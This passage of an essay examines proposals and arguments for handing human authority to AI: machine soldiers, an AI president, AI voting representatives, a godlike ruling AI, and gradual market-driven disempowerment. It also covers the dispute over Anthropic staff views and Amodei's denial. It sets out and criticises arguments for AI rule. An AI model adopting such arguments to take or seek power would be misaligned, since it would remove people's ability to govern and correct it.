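Alexander offers five visions of handover, from weakest to strongest. In the first, which he calls Kemalist AI, the machine soldiers are loyal to democracy and not to any person or office. He argues that this preserves the present safeguard, since a country already entrusts its government to soldiers who believe in democracy. He admits that the machine version would be more final.

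The name presumably refers to the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of the republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. That history is a warning as well as a model, because the army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and after the first coup the new authorities hanged the deposed prime minister, Adnan Menderes. Soldiers who are loyal to an idea have to decide what it requires. If a president who had just lost an election claimed fraud and ordered the army to guard the ballot boxes, human officers might disagree, stall or wait for a court. Machine soldiers with the same training would probably all reach the same conclusion, so if it was wrong, no regiment would refuse to act on it.

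In the second vision, an AI holds office. Alexander imagines future elections in which psychopaths win votes with AI-made propaganda and loot a state guarded by honest machines, which would make it tempting to let the machines govern. He proposes a constitutional amendment that allows an AI to run for president, and invents a 2028 election between four human politicians and a perfectly aligned "Claude 10". Claude is smarter than its opponents, cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and knows when to defer to the public. Its policies are also closer to the reader's own. Alexander asks whether the reader would vote for it.

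By his own account, though, voters in such an election would be surrounded by the most persuasive propaganda ever made. They would know only that Claude had passed its tests and that its supporters said it was perfectly aligned. A voter might still take the risk for four years, because the amendment only lets an AI stand for an office with fixed terms. But fixed terms protect voters only if the army is willing to remove a president who lost. If the president and the soldiers were copies of one model, the same hidden fault could affect both.

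In the third vision, the Parliament of Angels, each citizen trains a personal AI representative by writing essays, answering a questionnaire or naming a favourite pundit. The representative votes as the citizen would if they were smarter, better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate. Alexander wants to avoid both corrupt politicians and the weaknesses of direct democracy. In California, he says, interest groups propose measures with titles like the End Homelessness Act that spend almost all the money on the groups themselves, but an AI representative would read the whole bill.

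Asimov's Multivac questioned one shop clerk and worked out how everybody else would have voted. Alexander instead gives each citizen a separate representative that the citizen can overrule, which makes this the easiest of his proposals to reverse. The proposal is vulnerable to whoever supplies the representatives. If one company supplied 40 million of them and a slight bias switched 2% of their votes on a bill, 800,000 votes would switch without any citizen changing their mind. People who checked only their own representative would be unlikely to notice.

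Alexander calls the fifth vision "God". In the passage Teslo quotes, Alexander says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They could prompt it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Unlike Sledge's humanoids, which had a badly written instruction, this machine would have almost no instructions. Errors of wording would no longer matter, but people would also have no standard to hold the machine to.

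Teslo, who thinks Alexander favours this last vision, asks how anyone could establish that such a machine was benevolent. She also cannot see at what point most of humanity would consent, or what democracy would mean afterwards. Alexander's condition that people be satisfied makes the question of consent more pressing, because a few hundred engineers could satisfy themselves on behalf of eight billion people.

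In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), the American essayist Jack Despain Zhou makes the deeper objection that no machine could be aligned with humanity, because humanity has no single will. He thinks that even one person has conflicting wishes. Since no ruler can satisfy them all, he argues, a permanent peace would leave some people permanently on the losing side, and they would be right to reject it. He writes, "I do not consent," and denies that there is any "view from nowhere" from which to judge.

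If Zhou is right, no machine could be an impartial arbiter for the whole of life, because it would need a standard for weighing one person's aims against another's, and every such standard favours somebody. Human courts and parliaments have the same problem, but someone who loses an election can try again, and a parliament can change the law behind a verdict. Zhou's argument therefore applies mostly to permanent rulers, and is much weaker against a machine that divides a river's water between two villages for a year.

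### Handing over without deciding to

Alexander writes as if people would choose a handover. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, describes how one could happen without a choice. He adapted the piece from a Harvard lecture and presents it as his own view, not OpenAI's. He imagines a firm whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, invest its money and make its products, all better than people could even with AI's help. Human managers only slow the firm down, so its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If competition pushes every firm the same way, the market may come to serve machines' demands as much as people's, or more. Ball thinks people might benefit enormously, or might no longer have much influence over anything.

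The "silent consensus" of his title is the seldom-stated expectation that human primacy will end. An AI developer whom Teslo met in San Francisco seems to share that expectation. He told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other once superintelligence existed and thought it better than everyone dying.

Forster's characters also slid into dependence without anyone deciding on it, but Ball's account relies less on laziness. Each owner in his example makes a sensible choice, and one who refused might go bankrupt. Underhill had the same trouble when his customers and his bank switched to the humanoids. A law requiring human managers would help only if it applied to every competitor, including foreign ones. This process is also slower than a coup and easier to see. A government could measure how many decisions firms had passed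 to machines, and could set limits as long as it still controlled the police and courts.

### The Axios report

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined the argument in November. "I want people to have the agency over the future," he said, according to NDTV Profit, and he called it important to advocate for this. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He was responding to an Anthropic breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem, which had made him think about superintelligence approaching.

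On 25 November, Axios reported that leading AI executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's summary of the report, unnamed sources said that some employees associated with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that humans "will and should" hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Rival companies also privately worried that such talk would increase political opposition to AI.

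The phrase "will and should" combines a forecast with a recommendation. Teslo's acquaintance accepted the forecast but regretted the prospect, and someone describing him to a reporter could easily make him sound like an advocate. Ball, speaking on the record to Axios, called the idea "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" and added that some people who hold it think the outcome would be good, but not all do.

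The people who spoke publicly did not accuse Anthropic by name. The company's spokesperson said that Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight. The spokesperson was addressing Amodei's position and the company's product, while the unnamed sources were talking about what some employees believe, so all of these statements could be true.

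Axios also cited a slide from several years earlier that had come out in a lawsuit. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan wrote the slide, which includes a question about the company's vision for a better world, with "utopia ruled by god in a box" in brackets. The slide is better evidence than an anonymous remark because anyone can read it. But the phrase is in brackets on an internal slide that also includes a question about whether 15 years equals infinity, so it may have been partly a joke, and it doesn't establish that the company had a plan.

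### What Amodei denied

Amodei replied the same day in a long post on X, which NDTV Profit reprinted. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will to AI systems. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since Greek and Roman times that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination even if it is true. He argued that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

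Like Sparrow's objection to domination, this reply is strong because it applies even if nothing is wrong with the machine. But it fits some of Alexander's proposals better than others. The machine he calls "God" would be an autocrat by any definition. Claude 10 would have to win an election, and a personal representative would have to accept its owner's corrections, so neither is obviously an autocrat. To object to these two, Amodei would need a further reason why citizens may not freely choose a machine. One such reason is that they might not be able to change their minds later, but whether they could depends on how the office works.

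He says even less about machine soldiers. Amodei wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, and Alexander worries that those processes survive only because soldiers and workers would defend them. Amodei had once said that fully autonomous weapons might "one day be needed for the defense of democracy". In his post, he called it fairly absurd to hold this against him, since he had risked the company's future by refusing to let its existing models be used in such weapons. The refusal is good evidence of his present policy, but if democracies ever field such weapons, someone will have to decide whose orders they obey and when they should refuse.

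Altman and Wang leave the same gap. If "people" means everybody, they need a way for everybody to control an army of machines. If it means elected leaders or the heads of companies, Alexander's would-be tyrants are among the people whose agency they defend. Their position is stronger against the kind of drift Ball describes. People who believe a handover is inevitable may stop resisting it, so senior figures in the industry can make it less likely by saying publicly that they won't accept it.

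Amodei also distinguished governing the world from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favoured much of this automation, but wrote that it might be right to slow some uses to protect jobs, that people must be careful about trusting AI with safety research, and that many people would rather do some things themselves. He repeated that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision.

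The distinction is useful, but a government consists largely of tasks. If machines did all of them, ministers could keep every legal power and still lose control in the quiet way Dunn describes in Britain. Amodei admits that there are many hard cases and that no single person should decide them.

He ended by accusing some AI executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. The products are indeed similar, which supports his charge, but it could also apply to his own post, since Anthropic has customers and regulators to reassure too. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have expressed support more explicitly.

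Amodei's praise for the Culture in *Machines of Loving Grace* partly supports Williams, since Banks's Minds rule that society. But Amodei took his lesson from the Culture's values, and the same essay describes AI helping citizens find common ground, which leaves the decisions to them. A reader may conclude that Amodei is building something that will make a handover likely, but that is a criticism of his judgement and doesn't show that he wants a handover.

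### Whether to build it at all

On the day of the Axios report, a critic in Obsolete accepted that Amodei talks about democracy but said he involves the public too late. The critic argued that any legitimate democratic process for a technology this important would begin by deciding whether to build it, whereas Amodei and his rivals have already decided and ask the public only how to adjust the result. Anthropic once worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to consult about 1,000 Americans on Claude's rules, but the critic called this little more than "market research" because the company chose what to do with the answers.

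The timing makes this objection stronger, because the machines could arrive before the democratic control that is supposed to govern them. Amodei has said that systems he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre could arrive as early as 2027. In a February 2026 podcast, he said that representative government might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow. When CBS asked him that September whether he would give the technology to the government, he talked about oversight by a combination of elected governments and said it would take years to arrange.

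The critic asked Amodei whether any country's public would vote to build a general substitute for its own labour, or to let AI systems improve themselves. Polls suggest that many voters would at least want AI development to go more slowly. But nobody has held such a vote, and the result would depend on whether the question was about replacing workers or curing cancer.

Nobody voted for the car or the internet either, but their makers did not warn that they might end the human species, whereas Amodei has warned about catastrophic risks from his own industry's work. The critic places most of the blame for the lack of a public decision on the companies, but elected legislatures share it because they could have stopped or limited the work and have mostly chosen not to.

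People who reject handover still need a plan for a world with superintelligence, and the obvious plans are unstable. If humans keep command of the machines, power may pass to the few who give the orders, as Alexander fears. If everyone has their own machine, competition pushes each owner to let it act more freely. People might use trusted AI systems to watch the untrusted ones, but the trusted systems would have to stay ahead, which would probably require a limit on how fast AI improves. These systems would also come to hold much of the power that people had meant to keep.

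The remaining option is not to build superintelligence at all. This avoids every problem in Alexander's essay, because soldiers and workers remain human and no machine is strong enough to rule. But it would deprive people of any cures and wealth superintelligence might have brought, and it needs enforcement. A country that secretly went ahead might gain an overwhelming advantage, so the others would need inspectors and a credible penalty. The planets in *The Day the Earth Stood Still* faced this problem with weapons and solved it by creating the robots. Human inspectors might be enough on one planet, since training the largest models takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide, but inspection would become harder if smaller data centres could do the same work.

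### Labradors, gods and fables

Much of the language in this dispute comes from fiction or sounds as if it does. Elon Musk, who admires the Culture novels, has said for more than a decade that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors". NDTV Profit treats this as a warning rather than an endorsement. That was probably fair once, but Musk has more recently called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Teslo, who quotes the remark, reads it as a sign that he has accepted humanity's replacement.

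The Labrador, like Minsky's pets, helps the argument by separating being treated well from having control. But the comparison assumes what it needs to show, because it starts with a dog that already has an owner and leaves out the disputed decision of whether to hand over control. A dog cannot design its owner or refuse to create one, but people can still do either with AI.

The phrase "god in a box" contradicts itself, because a god that rules is not confined. If the box does confine it, the real ruler is whoever controls the box. Wiener made the same point in 1950 about the owners of governing machines, so the phrase is more revealing than its author may have intended. The word "god" on its own is less helpful because it presupposes that the machine is good, as Luck's comparison did. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, used religion for the opposite purpose, citing Genesis to argue that God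 gave people dominion over the Earth. That may settle the matter for a believer, but it gives others no reason to agree.

Alexander expects readers to treat the story of his honest AI president, Claude 10, as a fable in which the machine turns out to be monstrous or fatally flawed. He thinks this is too cynical, since a machine can cut a perfectly straight edge even though people are proverbially made from crooked timber. He is right that a habit learned from stories is not an argument, and a reader who is waiting for the twist has stopped considering whether Claude 10 would govern well.

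But Alexander describes the fiction too narrowly. The humanoids have no hidden flaw, because the instruction that ruins Underhill's life is printed on their chests. Asimov's Machines, if Calvin is right, do what she admires them for. Neither story needs a twist for readers to object to its machines. Alexander's stipulation that the AI president is perfect also resembles the plot device he complains about, in which it is secretly wicked. In both cases, the author has already decided the question that a voter would most need to investigate.

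Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, thinks stories have shaped the whole field. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) calls AI a science-fictional idea because its makers are trying to build something they don't understand even in humans, and because models learn from stories about AI and come to resemble them. He adds that the industry's leaders misread those stories, since Altman alluded to the film *Her* when he introduced a version of ChatGPT and researchers joke nervously about creating Skynet.

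Finn borrows the term "artificial state" from the historian Jill Lepore, who uses it for the digital systems that governments and companies use to automate and control public debate. He worries that people treat such systems as oracles, and cites an experiment in which participants in a simulated drone strike often changed their decision when an AI disagreed about whether the target was an enemy. If people already defer to a machine that only gives advice, formally handing it control may change little.

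He claims more broadly that the rise of AI seems inevitable only because enough people imagine it that way. This usefully counters the fatalism that Teslo met and reminds readers that engineers and investors make choices. It explains less about the competition in Ball's example. An owner uninfluenced by fiction would still lose money by keeping slow human managers, so keeping them would require a law as well as a better story about AI.

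O'Sullivan (2025) goes further in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, arguing that science fiction now serves as a "quasi-political forecast" that benefits the people who make it. He argues that executives who warn of a godlike machine cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians and draw attention away from workers whom algorithms already supervise. The charge of self-interest is plausible, but a warning that benefits executives can still be true. O'Sullivan called the danger theoretical in December 2025, which became harder to maintain after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems the following year. His point about workers fits Ball's account, since a handover that nobody decided on would begin in places such as warehouses where software already sets the pace.
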